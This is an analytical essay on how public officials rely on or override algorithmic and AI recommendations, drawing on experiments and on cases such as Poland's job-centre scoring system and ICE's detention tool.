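Officers trusted the system more when it agreed with their professional judgment. Without an explanation, average trust was 5.26 for advice that matched their judgment and 4.73 for advice that did not. With an explanation, the figures were 5.25 and 4.98. Explanations had no statistically significant effect. Officers who trusted a recommendation more were somewhat more likely to follow it.

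Officers trusted recommendations that contradicted their own view at most about half a point less than those that confirmed it. They still trusted the contradicting recommendations on the whole, rating them 4.73, which is above the middle of the scale. Selten and colleagues' conclusion that officers trust only recommendations that confirm what they already thought is therefore too strong. The study's main outcome was also a rating of trust, not a measure of what officers did.

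It's also not obvious that this pattern is a bias. Suppose an officer's hunches about the escape route and the system's predictions are each right 70% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. When the two agree, they are right about 84% of the time, but when they disagree, the system is right only half the time. So an officer who reasoned perfectly would trust the system much more when it agreed with her. The pattern would be a bias if her hunches were no better than chance, or if she gave them more weight than their accuracy justified. But nobody knows the right answers in these invented cases, so we can't tell from the experiment whether either was true.

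The result is evidence that officers do not defer blindly. It also suggests a limit on staff review, as Selten and colleagues point out, because officers are least likely to catch an error that fits their own expectations. A system trained on the records of past police work may well make such errors.

### What social workers say they do

Snow (2021), in *From satisficing to artificing*, interviewed 13 people in children's services in Britain and the United States about three software tools. Two used AI, and the third applied fixed rules to data such as school attendance. Snow classified nine of the 13 as combining the tool's output with their own judgment, five as ignoring it and one as deferring to it. The numbers add up to more than 13 because some people fitted more than one group.

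People who ignored the tools often knew little about them. One thought that a tool relied on old data when it updated regularly. Others had seen a tool fail. One social worker went to a school to discuss a child whom the software had flagged as high risk, and staff told her that the child had died. Earlier laboratory research by Dietvorst and colleagues found that people abandon an algorithm after a mistake more readily than they abandon a person who makes the same one. In Snow's interviews, whether anybody listened to complaints also seemed to matter. Two people knew that the tool they both used had outdated data. One had complained without result and ignored the tool. The other, whose managers had invited her to help fix the problem, kept using it.

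The only social worker who deferred to the software said early in her interview that even five risk flags would not guide her decision. Snow then described a child with five flags whom the social worker had met and had no concerns about. The social worker replied that five flags were very significant and that she would investigate. Snow suspects she was moved more by caution than by trust in the software, since in child protection an unnecessary visit is usually easier to defend than a missed case of abuse. No interviewee described dropping a case against their own judgment because the score was low.

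That exchange is also a reason to be careful with interviews. The social worker's account of herself did not match what she said she would do ten minutes later, and neither is a record of what she did. Five of the 13 were not yet using their tool, so they were predicting their own behaviour. People may also find deference easier to see in others. In interviews for *Fault Lines* (2026), British public sector staff said that public servants tended to rely too much on AI output. One described a social worker who used Microsoft's Copilot to summarise an assessment and found that the summary said something completely different. This is a little odd as evidence of over-reliance, because she caught the error by reading the text, but the participant's point was that the client might otherwise have received the wrong care plan.

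### Deferring more than what?

Whether officials defer to algorithms more than they should depends on the standard, and the research uses at least two. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc asked whether people follow an algorithm more than they would follow a human adviser. Another standard is whether people follow an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. Someone who believes every adviser, human or machine, defers too much by the second standard but not by the first.

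The relevant standard depends on what the agency is changing. If it is replacing a medical assessor with software, it needs to know whether caseworkers will question the software less than they questioned the assessor. If caseworkers used to decide alone, the useful comparison is between the decisions they make with the software and those they made without advice.

Both standards apply to an experiment by Kahn and colleagues, which compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, with 702 young people from nine countries who had some university education. Participants had a few seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, randomly right or wrong, from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

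Neither group showed much sign of automation bias by the first standard, because neither changed its answers significantly more often for the AI than for the human analyst. But the cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when told the adviser had been extensively tested as when told testing was still under way.

There was some excessive deference by the second standard. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer against a guide, Kahn and colleagues estimate that members of the public followed wrong AI advice about 18% of the time and cadets about 8%. They suggest that military education and training in AI are a likely reason for the difference, but don't claim to have proved it. The difference may also reflect when the groups were surveyed, since the public took part in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, or the cadets' greater skill at the task. In the practice rounds,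 cadets identified 77% of the aircraft correctly and the public 52%, which is barely better than chance. It is sensible for someone who is guessing to take a well-tested system's advice, even when it turns out to be wrong. The estimates adjust for practice scores, but following wrong advice still doesn't necessarily show excessive deference.

The same experiment shows how much these rates depend on the denominator. Its headline rates of automation bias, 9% for the public and 3.9% for cadets, are about half the estimates above because they are shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those where the advice was right. The headline rate of algorithm aversion, about 45% in both groups, is more misleading because it counts everyone who did not change their answer after correct advice. Judging by the number of rounds in the calculation, that includes people who had already answered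 correctly, so the true rate of aversion is probably much lower.

The experiment in *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of these problems because it includes a group that received no advice. The participants were 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles that help people apply for food stamps. They are not officials and can't approve or refuse applications, but they work with the same rules. Each answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about eligibility, and the researchers asked them not to look anything up. Ninety-four of them also saw a chatbot's suggestion with each question. The researchers wrote the suggestions in advance, so they could set the chatbot's accuracy anywhere from 53% to 100%.

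| Accuracy of the chatbot | Caseworkers | Their average accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|
| No chatbot | 31 | 49% |
| 53–73% | 26 | 57% |
| 80–93% | 17 | 73% |
| 96–100% | 51 | 76% |

On the easy questions, which caseworkers without a chatbot answered best, a wrong suggestion from the chatbot cut accuracy by two thirds. This is good evidence of over-reliance, because the comparison group shows that many of these caseworkers would have answered correctly without the suggestion.

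But the caseworkers also relied on the chatbot too little. On the hardest questions, caseworkers without a chatbot scored 22% and those with a perfect one scored 65%, when copying its suggestions would have scored 100%. In the two groups with the better chatbots, anyone who copied every suggestion would have beaten the group's average. With a chatbot this accurate, general scepticism would probably lower scores, even though a manager who looked only at the wrong suggestions would tell staff to be more sceptical.

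The caseworkers' main difficulty was telling good suggestions from bad ones, so it's misleading to treat reliance as something agencies should simply increase or reduce. Copying a chatbot that is 90% accurate may produce better results overall than a caseworker's own judgment and still wrong some clients whom she would have served correctly. A client who loses food stamps that way doesn't benefit from the better answers other people received.

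### Why an override rate is not enough

An override rate mixes rejections of good advice with rejections of bad advice. Let q be the share of recommendations that are right, u the share of right recommendations that staff reject, and o the share of wrong recommendations that they accept. Then:

**override rate = q × u + (1 − q) × (1 − o)**

Only o measures errors of commission, and an agency can't calculate it from the override rate alone. For example, two hypothetical offices could each handle 1,000 recommendations and override 80. In the first, 950 recommendations are right. Staff reject 40 of those and 40 of the 50 wrong ones, so they accept 20% of the wrong advice. In the second, 700 are right. Staff reject 20 of those and 60 of the 300 wrong ones, so they accept 80% of the wrong advice. Both offices report an override rate of 8%, but the first accepts 10 wrong recommendations and the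 second accepts 240.

Staff who rarely override an algorithm are not necessarily biased toward it, even if its advice is often wrong, because they may have no way of knowing when it is wrong. If nothing in a claimant's file contradicts a mistaken score, an official can read the file carefully and still accept the score.

Override rates also change for reasons unrelated to trust. *Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel and Das, 2026) treats overrides as a limited resource that front-line workers must decide when to use. In records from services that allocate scarce housing, overrides rose when people had recently moved out, freeing places, and fell when the services were congested. They also peaked on Mondays and early in the financial year. Lower trust in the recommendations is an unlikely explanation for the Monday peak, while workers have a clear reason to use a vacancy when one is available.

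The formula also covers only the advice that staff receive, so it misses most errors of omission. In a system that flags cases, staff receive no advice to override when a case is not flagged. The experiments largely share this gap. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their design could detect only errors of commission, and none of the Dutch experiments tested whether officials overlook a problem when the software is silent. In an office where unflagged cases close automatically, errors of omission may be more common than errors of commission.

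### Why the results differ

Studies disagree partly because they test different kinds of people. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used people recruited online, who earn more by finishing quickly and were judging matters they knew nothing about, such as whether an offender would commit another crime. All four studies that found no bias tested experts on tasks that fitted their jobs, and other studies of that kind found much weaker bias. The survey attributes the bias to a lack of incentive to check the advice. Lack of knowledge seems at least as likely a cause, since people who know nothing about a subject have no view of their own to compare with the computer's.

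Expertise doesn't fully explain why people resist advice, because even laypeople sometimes hardly react to it. *Man and machine* (2026) describes a laboratory study in which participants who saw an algorithm's prediction changed their own in only 7% of cases. Asking people to answer first may encourage them to stick to their answer. An official who sees the score before she opens the file has no first answer to defend, so such experiments could understate how much she defers.

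How much officials defer also depends on the score. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) found that child protection workers disregarded mid-range scores and paid attention to extreme ones. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) likewise found that scores changed decisions mainly for the children at highest predicted risk. Researchers who showed officials only a middling score might therefore conclude that officials ignore algorithms, while researchers who used a score of 99 might conclude the reverse.

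The direction of the advice may also matter, since officials may defer to whichever recommendation is safer for them, whether or not a machine made it. ICE officers rejected most recommendations to release people but almost none to detain them, and the social worker Snow describes gave way to a warning rather than a reassurance. Two examples from such different agencies don't establish this, but it would explain why experiments comparing algorithms with human experts so often find no difference. In those experiments, both advisers recommend the same thing and participants can't lose their jobs over either choice.

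The main weakness of vignettes, the short invented cases used in most of this research, is that they leave out the conditions of real office work. A participant reads a few of them without 60 other files waiting, and nothing happens to her or anyone else if she is wrong. Automation bias in real offices could be higher or lower than these studies find. A heavy caseload probably increases it, because checking takes time. Repetition could increase or reduce it, since a tool that is right month after month builds trust, while one that sends staff to ask about a dead child destroys it. Real consequences might make officials check more carefully, or might make them take the option that nobody will blame them for.

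Field experiments avoid some of these problems, and they suggest that deference may be too simple a description of what officials do. Arni and Körtner (2026), in *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment*, gave caseworkers in public employment agencies predictions of how long each job seeker would stay unemployed, in order to shift effort towards people at risk of long-term unemployment. The caseworkers revised their beliefs in response and changed how they worked, but not in the way the agencies had intended. They had accepted the algorithm's forecast without adopting the policy it was meant to serve, and measuring their trust in the algorithm would not have shown the difference.

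## How does what appears on the screen change the decision?

An agency can choose how a score looks, when it appears and how much work it takes to correct, but it can't easily change how much its staff trust the score. Researchers have tested several of these choices, mostly on people who were not officials. The effects tend to be modest, and a change can improve the average decision while making people worse at catching the system's mistakes.

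### A number, a colour or a category

The benefits office could show its caseworker the number 78, a red bar or the words "high risk". Colours and categories are quick to read, but they exaggerate differences at the boundary and hide differences within each category. If red starts at 70, claimants who score 69 and 71 look different, while claimants who score 71 and 99 look the same. Crossing a boundary can also affect some groups more than others. Green and Chen, in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, cite an analysis which found that judges in Broward County, Florida, penalised black defendants more harshly than white ones for crossing into a higher risk category.

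A score with no action attached may have little effect on the decision. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment on 19,545 real applications to a selective American university. Admissions officers saw a score from 1 to 10 beside each application. The researchers had built two models that were about equally accurate but gave different scores to 73% of applicants, and they randomly selected which model's score the officers saw.

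Showing the higher score instead of the lower one raised the chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. But the margin of error is about 0.65 points, and only about 4% of these applicants got in when officers saw the lower score, so the overall result is also consistent with a higher score improving an applicant's chances by a quarter. An effect that large seems unlikely, because the estimate was slightly negative among applicants whom at least one model scored 9 or 10.

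These were professionals making real decisions, so the result is more persuasive than most laboratory work. But the university set no threshold and recommended no action, which makes the setting very different from a benefits office that suspends payments when a score exceeds 70. The university meant the score mainly to help officers decide where to direct their attention. The two models also disagreed most in the middle of the range, where Eiermann and colleagues found that child protection workers disregarded scores anyway.

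Lee and colleagues compared one score with another, so they could not measure the effect of showing a score at all. Showing one may change what officials think the decision is about. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, Green and Chen (2021) had 2,140 laypeople make simulated government decisions and found that they gave more weight to risk when they saw risk scores. A caseworker who sees a score of 78 might likewise think more about fraud and less about whether the family can buy food, so she could make a worse decision even if she predicted misreporting more accurately.

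### Judging before seeing the score

In March 2019, Green and Chen compared several screen designs using the same cases. They recruited 1,156 online workers to predict whether defendants would miss court or be rearrested before trial, and 732 to predict whether borrowers would default. Each participant read 40 short profiles and estimated the risk for each from 0% to 100%. One group saw only the profiles, and another also saw the model's estimate. The remaining groups saw the estimate already filled in as their answer, saw it only after giving a first answer, saw it with an explanation, or learned the actual outcome after each prediction.

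Participants earned more for better predictions, which Green and Chen scored like this:

**score = 1 − (prediction − outcome)²**

The outcome is 1 if the bad event happened and 0 if it did not. Someone who predicts 30% for a defendant who causes no trouble scores 1 − 0.3², or 0.91.

| What participants saw | Average score, defendants | Average score, loans |
|---|---:|---:|
| Profile only | 0.750 | 0.757 |
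| Profile and model's figure | 0.774 | 0.802 |
| Figure after a first answer: first answer | 0.772 | 0.799 |
| Figure after a first answer: final answer | 0.782 | 0.813 |
| Figure, then the real outcome | 0.751 | 0.779 |
| *Model alone* | 0.803 | 0.823 |

Judging first produced the best results in both tasks. Feedback produced worse results than the plain figure, apparently because participants started to answer 0% or 100% after seeing that each event either happened or didn't. Pre-filling the answer and adding an explanation made no statistically significant difference compared with the plain figure.

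All the human scores were low, though. Someone who answered 50% every time would have scored 0.75, about the same as participants who saw only the defendants' profiles. Answering 30% every time would have scored about 0.78 for defendants and 0.81 for loans, which matches the group that judged first. Participants may therefore have learned from the model mainly how common bad outcomes are. This would explain why the group that judged first gave initial answers, before seeing the model's figure for that case, that were almost as good as the answers of people who could see it. An experienced judge or loan officer presumably already knows roughly how common bad outcomes are, and would gain less from the model.

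Judging first may also have reduced racial bias. When the model's figure was higher than unaided participants' average estimate, people who saw it straight away gave it a weight of 0.50 for black defendants and 0.12 for white ones, a gap of 0.38. In the judge-first group the gap was 0.07. This comparison makes judging first look better than it should, because Green and Chen measured this group's movement from each person's own first answer, which leaves out any prejudice in that answer. But the racial gap in how far final answers departed from the model's figure was also smaller with judging first, at 0.6 percentage points rather than 2.3. This measure doesn't have the same problem, so at least some of the improvement is probably real. Green and Chen had also found biased responses to risk scores in an earlier experiment, reported in *Disparate Interactions* (2019).

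An official who judges a file before seeing its score has her own view to compare with the score, so she can notice a disagreement. Judging first takes more time, mostly for reading. As an invented example, suppose a caseworker has 40 files a day, and a low score lets her skim 30 of them in 5 minutes each instead of reading them in 12. If she has to judge every file before seeing its score, she loses the 210 minutes that skimming saved and spends about 10 more entering her first answers. Any agency that bought the software to decide which files deserve attention would face the same problem. It could require first judgments on a random tenth of files, which would add about 22 minutes a day and also give it a record of what staff decide without the score, but staff would still see the score first on the other files.

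### An answer already on the form

When the screen fills in the algorithm's answer in advance, users can accept it by doing nothing. Prefilling made little difference in Green and Chen's experiment, perhaps because participants could change the answer with one click and could earn money by getting it right.

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested how well professionals correct a plainly wrong proposed answer. They showed 1,339 Greek teachers a pupil's exercise with a proposed mark of 5 out of 10, randomly attributed to either a colleague or an AI system. A list showed which of the pupil's five answers were correct, so teachers could work out that the right mark was 8 in one version and 2 in the other. The teachers then gave their own mark.

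When the proposed mark was too harsh, teachers who thought it came from a colleague ended up an average of 1.38 points away from the right mark, compared with 1.58 points for those who thought it came from AI. After adjustment for differences between the teachers, the gap was 0.3 points, or 22%. When the proposed mark was too generous, the label made no statistically significant difference.

The label seems to have mattered much less than the proposed mark. That mark was three points too low, and both groups corrected only about half of the error, even though the correct answer was easy to work out. But no group marked the exercise without a proposal, so some of the remaining error may reflect how these teachers mark anyway, since some may dislike giving a pupil 2 out of 10.

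The difference between harsh and generous marks is less certain. The estimate for generous marks is too imprecise to rule out the same 0.3-point effect, although Goulas and colleagues found a statistically significant difference when they analysed both cases together. They suggest that teachers see harshness as a sign of competence. Yet teachers rated the AI as less able than a human colleague even when the mark was harsh. They gave these ratings after marking, however, so the ratings are weak evidence of why they marked as they did.

 

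The teachers were marking an invented pupil's work, but marking is part of their job, and Lipsky counted teachers among his street-level bureaucrats. The result should therefore apply to officials better than results from most experiments with online workers. It also fits the behaviour of the ICE officers, who rarely overrode advice to detain. Real files are harder to judge than the work in this exercise because they seldom come with a list of which entries are correct.

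### The effort of correcting

Rejecting an output often takes more work than accepting it. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025; published in a journal in 2026) measured the effect of a small amount of extra work. In the study, 2,784 online workers checked figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from companies' reports on greenhouse gas emissions. Everyone marked figures as correct or incorrect, but half also had to type the right value whenever they chose "incorrect".

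People who had to type the value made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong figures. They also rejected fewer right ones, and their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%, but accuracy did not differ after adjusting for participants' characteristics. So the extra work discouraged both correct and mistaken corrections.

Accuracy was measured on seven figures, four wrong and three right. If the typing requirement made people miss 3 percentage points more of the wrong figures, they must have rejected about 9 points fewer of the right ones for accuracy to rise by 2 points. Much of this may be due to the BlackBerry table. The AI's figure for it was right, but only 21% of participants judged it correctly, because the table required specialist knowledge. Anything that discouraged people from rejecting that figure would have raised their accuracy without improving their understanding.

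The kinds of errors people missed may matter more to an agency than the effect of typing. The online workers caught 82% of misspelled or invented figures and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category of emissions, but only 31% of errors that broke the rules for what counts as a valid figure. A benefits caseworker might similarly notice a mistyped income but miss that the software had counted the wrong people as members of the household. She should catch more of these errors than the online workers did, because she has training in the rules and they did not.

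Beck and colleagues also found that people who were sceptical of AI were more accurate. But more than half of the figures that counted were wrong, so people inclined to reject them had an advantage. Scepticism would help less with a system that is usually right. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no meaningful difference.

Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the outputs and another correct them, so that people who find errors don't create extra work for themselves. This would suit data entry better than casework, where the second official might have to read the whole file again. Unlike typing a number, giving written reasons and seeking a supervisor's approval also expose an official to blame.

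### Explanations and warnings

An explanation of the score of 78 might list three late income reports and a recent change of address. The caseworker can check whether those facts are true. But the list describes how the software arrived at the score, and it can be accurate even when the claimant has done nothing wrong. For example, the reports may have been late because the office lost his letters. If the listed factors sound sensible, the caseworker may accept the score without checking why the reports were late.

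An explanation that makes staff accept more recommendations, whether right or wrong, can still look successful in a trial. Suppose 90 of every 100 recommendations are right, and the explanation raises acceptance of both kinds by 10 percentage points. Staff then accept nine more right recommendations and one more wrong one. If rejecting a right recommendation always causes a mistake and rejecting a wrong one always prevents one, accuracy rises by eight percentage points. But staff now catch fewer errors, and catching errors was the reason for having them check.

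The experiments provide stronger evidence that explanations fail to help than that they raise acceptance. When the model's figure was more accurate, people who saw explanations relied on it more in Green and Chen's loans task but less in the defendants task. The explanations in the Dutch police experiment had no statistically significant effect on trust. Beck and colleagues cite research in which misleading explanations reduced performance even when the AI's suggestion was correct.

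*Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments, set in a medical context, in which warning people about AI errors and biases made them less likely to adopt the AI's bias. However, a warning on every screen might lose its effect over months of use, and it doesn't help an official identify which outputs are wrong.

### Reviewing a text instead of a score

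Language models can now summarise a claimant's file or draft the decision letter. A draft is a pre-filled answer, but it takes longer to correct than a number because the official has to rewrite the text. A summary can replace the evidence an official would use to check it. A caseworker who sees a score of 78 beside a correct payslip can notice that they conflict, but a summary that leaves out the payslip gives her no sign of a problem.

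Breakthrough Journal's *When the Machine Is Usually Right* describes this as an error that leaves no obvious trace, so nothing prompts a review. It argues that experts are better protected because they have the skills to recognise mistakes. That is plausible for a false statement, such as an unlikely diagnosis. But expertise helps less with an omission, because even an excellent social worker can't tell from a summary that it left out a grandmother's phone call.

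In the near miss with Microsoft's Copilot that *Fault Lines* describes, the summary contained something wrong, which is easier to catch than something left out. One second-hand story doesn't show how often such errors occur, and the councils may not know either, since interviewees said that error rates and near misses rarely came up in council discussions of AI.

Checking every summary against its source would cancel the time saved. If a file takes 40 minutes to read and its summary takes 5, an official who reads both spends 45 minutes, five more than without the software. If she checks one file in ten, she averages 9 minutes per file but can catch at most about a tenth of the omissions. Such checks would help estimate how often the software leaves things out, but they would do little for the people whose files nobody checked.

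Staff sometimes use software that their agency didn't choose. Interviewees in *Fault Lines* said that council staff were secretly using ChatGPT and pasting in sensitive case notes, despite national guidance against it. One interviewee called their council's AI policy long-winded and full of jargon, and said it was "buried somewhere". Staff who use ChatGPT this way are following their own procedure, and the agency may have no record that software contributed to the decision.

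AI drafting raises a further worry in services for children with special educational needs and disabilities, where the law requires individual plans. One interviewee said parents feared that "all the plans will start looking the same". Others hoped that AI would provide a basic level of quality however tired the staff were. Both could happen, and an official who reviews one plan at a time would probably not notice that the plans were alike, because each might look reasonable by itself.

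In *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services*, Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026) worked with a large Canadian child welfare agency that feared it was staying involved with some families for too long. They used language models to compare caseworkers' notes with the goals in each family's service plan. The models could help track progress and flag departures from the plan, but they missed developments that required the judgment of a trained social worker, which is where practitioners would have wanted help. The study suggests that summaries of casework may fall short in the same way.

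One plan, for example, aimed to help parents resolve conflict in a healthy way, and one step was for one person to learn to control his anger. A model could find a note that he had attended a course, but judging whether the conflict at home had changed requires interpretation. Moon and colleagues tested the models on case notes and did not measure how caseworkers' decisions changed, so the study can't show whether staff would over-rely on such a tool. It also used Llama 3.1, now an old model. Newer models would probably do better with the same notes, but they still couldn't recover what a caseworker saw and didn't write down.

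## What happens when staff must justify departing from the recommendation?

In a study by Beck and colleagues, online workers corrected fewer figures when each correction required typing one number. An official who disagrees with the software may have to write reasons, get a supervisor's signature or take the blame if things go wrong, while agreeing still takes one click. She keeps her legal power to disagree, but she has to be surer of her judgment before using it is worth the effort and risk.

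### How sure an official has to be

Let p be the caseworker's probability that a recommendation is wrong. Accepting a wrong recommendation costs her 10, in whatever units she cares about, and so does rejecting a right one. Departing from the recommendation also costs her c, whatever happens afterwards. She departs if:

**10p > 10(1 − p) + c**, or more simply **p > 0.5 + c/20**

If c is 0, she departs whenever she thinks the recommendation is more likely wrong than right. If c is 4, she departs only when p is above 0.7. If c is 10 or more, she never departs, even if she is certain the recommendation is wrong.

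The requirement changes the result when p is between 0.5 and 0.7. If she correctly puts the chance that the recommendation is wrong at 60% in each of 100 files, departing from all the recommendations would produce 40 mistakes and accepting them all would produce 60. With c at 4 she accepts them, so 20 more people get a wrong decision.

Whether this outcome is bad depends on what c consists of. If it is time, writing 100 justifications takes time worth 400 and avoids mistakes worth 200, so the office may do better to spend that time on other claimants. If c is the fear of a reprimand, nobody gains when she avoids it, and the 20 extra mistakes are a pure loss. Most real requirements probably involve both.

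The 10 measures how much a mistake matters to the official, which may be much less than it matters to the claimant. If that figure were 100, the same form would raise the certainty she needs only to 0.52. If it were 2, she would not fill in the form however certain she was. So the form deters officials most when they have least reason to care about the result, for instance because they will never hear of the claimant again.

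### When officials pay only for mistakes

An official who departs from the recommendation has to do the paperwork even if she turns out to be right, but she usually escapes blame in that case. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, formally model a penalty that works like blame. An official chooses between a safe action, such as jailing a defendant, and a risky one, such as releasing him. She suffers an extra loss only if she goes against the recommendation and turns out to be wrong. They expect such a loss because departures may trigger audits or a backlash, and because people generally feel losses more keenly than gains relative to a reference point, which here is the recommended action.

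In the notation above, an extra loss of d changes the bar to (10 + d)/(20 + d). The bar is about 0.58 when d is 4 and doesn't reach 0.7 until d exceeds 13. An official who is certain still departs from the recommendation however large d becomes, although paperwork can stop even her.

McLaughlin and Spiess illustrate the model with a simple case. The official and the algorithm each hold one piece of private information, a number that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The defendant will cause trouble if the two numbers add up to 1 or more. The algorithm recommends detention when its own number is above one half, and release otherwise. If wrongful detention and wrongful release are equally costly, the error rates work out as follows:

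| Situation | Wrongly detained | Wrongly released | All mistakes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Official alone | 12.5% | 12.5% | 25% |
| With recommendation, no extra loss | 6.3% | 6.3% | 12.5% |
| She never overrides advice to detain | 15.6% | 3.1% | 18.8% |
| She never overrides any advice | 12.5% | 12.5% | 25% |

An official who is too afraid to override a recommendation to detain still makes fewer mistakes than one with no algorithm, but more of her mistakes are wrongful detentions than in either of the first two rows of the table. If she is too afraid to override any recommendation, the office loses everything it gained from combining her knowledge with the algorithm's recommendations. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that in some settings, giving officials any recommendation leads to even worse decisions than giving them none.

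One proposal is that a designer who knows officials are afraid to override a particular recommendation should make the system issue it less often, and have the system give no recommendation when its prediction is least certain. ICE did roughly the opposite in 2017, when it changed its software to recommend detention more often to officers who almost never overrode that advice.

The main model assumes that the official and her agency want the same thing, apart from her fear of being caught out, so extra deference always does harm in the model. People who defend a duty to give reasons usually doubt this assumption because they think some officials depart from recommendations out of prejudice or favouritism.

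### Poland's three categories

The best-documented case of staff having to justify departing from a recommendation comes from Polish job centres. From 2014 to 2019, the centres used a 24-question scoring system to sort unemployed people into three categories. The computer filled in eight answers from existing records, and a counsellor filled in the other 16 during an interview. The category determined what help a person could apply for. People in the third category, roughly a third of the unemployed, were not eligible for any of the regular programmes, and the special programmes meant for them hardly existed.

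Counsellors could change the category, but they had to type a justification, which the ministry could check. The software also warned them that it recorded every change. Counsellors changed 0.58% of categories, according to Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska's *Changing social citizenship through information technology*. Nearly half (49.3%) had changed at least one, which suggests that most knew how. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur's *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law* (2025) puts the share of categories changed at below 4%.

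Admiration for the system is unlikely to explain why counsellors changed so little. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, 44% of local job centres told a government evaluation that the system was useless in their daily work, and 80% wanted it changed. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur found that the ministry had tuned the formula to put 20% of people in the first category, 60% in the second and 20% in the third. The ministry had not designed the categories to measure anyone's chances of finding work, and it later changed the target to 15–70–15 without telling the public. By its own estimate, the change would move more than a tenth of the unemployed to a different category.

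Heavy caseloads probably explain much of this. In 2014 there were on average 234 unemployed people for each counsellor, and the average interview lasted 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds for each question the counsellor had to fill in. A five-minute justification would have doubled the time spent on a client. After such a short conversation, a counsellor may also have little basis for thinking the computer wrong, which would keep p close to whatever she assumed at the start. AlgorithmWatch adds that staff feared repercussions from supervisors if someone later questioned their decision.

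The small benefit to clients may also have discouraged staff from writing a justification that the ministry might read. Before the reform, fewer than 13 in 100 registered unemployed people got a place on any programme in a year. If places stayed that scarce, moving a client into a better category often only let him apply for a place he would not get.

Counsellors also had an easier way to disagree, which was to choose answers that would produce the category they wanted, so that the software recorded no override. Many questions left room for this. The list of 22 obstacles to finding work did not include homelessness or a criminal record, so a counsellor with a homeless client had to tick something else. One described ticking "too much competition" if the client's main problem was having no address. In one office, staff made sure that homeless people ended up in the third category whatever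 their score. Clients couldn't correct the answers because the ministry advised counsellors not to show them the questionnaire.

The 0.58% therefore undercounts disagreement by an unknown amount. The decision rule also seems to leave out a drawback of requiring reasons. When staff must justify open departures but can adjust the data without explanation, some will adjust the data, and the agency will learn less about their judgment than if it had required no reasons. *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) describes these hidden workarounds and traces the reluctance to override to policy and to how offices were run. *How Context Matters* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, 2025) adds professionalism and technology, and contrasts all four factors with the mental limitations that earlier research on over-reliance emphasised.

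The Polish government abolished the system in 2019 for other reasons. The ombudsman had challenged it because people could not appeal against their category and because the rules on personal data were in a ministerial regulation instead of an act of parliament. In *The management of assistance intended for the unemployed* (2018), the Constitutional Tribunal ruled that the lack of a separate appeal was constitutional, but that the provision leaving the data rules to the minister was not. The judges gave the state 12 months before that provision lapsed. The national audit office had meanwhile found the system ineffective and potentially discriminatory. A better-drafted statute might have allowed the system to continue without changes to the text box or the warning.

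### Immigration officers, judges and other job centres

Officials using the British Home Office's Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) tool reportedly have to give reasons for rejecting its recommendations but not for accepting them. The Home Office told the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's information regulator, that the tool applies rules to a pool of records and recommends which immigration action an official could consider next. According to the ICO, the stated aim was to save staff the time spent searching for the next case.

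Staff might not bother to reject a recommendation to consider a case, because it seems harmless when an official still makes the decision. If the only mistake is that one file comes up before another, it barely affects the official, and even a short form for rejecting the recommendation is enough to make her accept it. The tool could end up setting the order in which the state pursues people because nobody has much reason to disagree with it. Outsiders can't easily check whether this has happened. When someone asked for the tool's rules, the ICO (2024) decided the Home Office could withhold parts of them under an exemption for immigration controls.

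New Jersey applies a similar requirement to judges. Under the bail reform that took effect in 2017, a judge who sets release conditions that differ from the recommendation in a defendant's risk assessment must explain why in the release order. c should be smaller for judges than for Polish counsellors, because judges routinely give reasons for their decisions and no supervisor can overrule them for a departure, although a higher court can. They may still fear blame for a release that goes wrong. The existence of the rule doesn't show how much it changes judges' decisions or whether their departures improve results. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, child protection staff need a supervisor's approval to depart from some high scores.

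Job centres elsewhere in Europe have tried tools like Poland's. Austria's employment service developed a model that sorted job seekers by their predicted chances of finding work but left the final decision to advisers. The data protection authority stopped it in 2020, before its planned national launch, partly out of concern that advisers would routinely adopt its results. That concern was reasonable given what had happened in Poland, but it was never tested, because the tool was stopped before anyone could count overrides. Sweden's employment service did use a statistical tool to help decide which job seekers could join a programme run by private providers. Its guidance reportedly told caseworkers to follow the recommendation as a general rule. Such an instruction can raise c even without a text box, because an official who departs from the recommendation also departs from the guidance.

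### A limited supply of overrides

Monitoring can have the same effect. If managers question anyone who overrides more than 5% of recommendations, a caseworker who handles 200 files a week can make only 10 overrides before the next one draws questions. Each override she makes early in the week leaves fewer she can make later without having to explain herself.

Pokharel and Das modeled this situation mathematically. An official has K overrides to use over T periods. In each period she sees how much good an override would do, and either uses one or saves it. The best policy is to override only when the gain is at least as large as the value of keeping that override for later. With two periods and one override, that value is the average gain in the second period. For example, if an override yields nothing in half of all cases, 4 in a quarter and 20 in the remaining quarter, the average is 6.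 She should therefore pass up a gain of 4 in the first period, even though she knows the recommendation is wrong.

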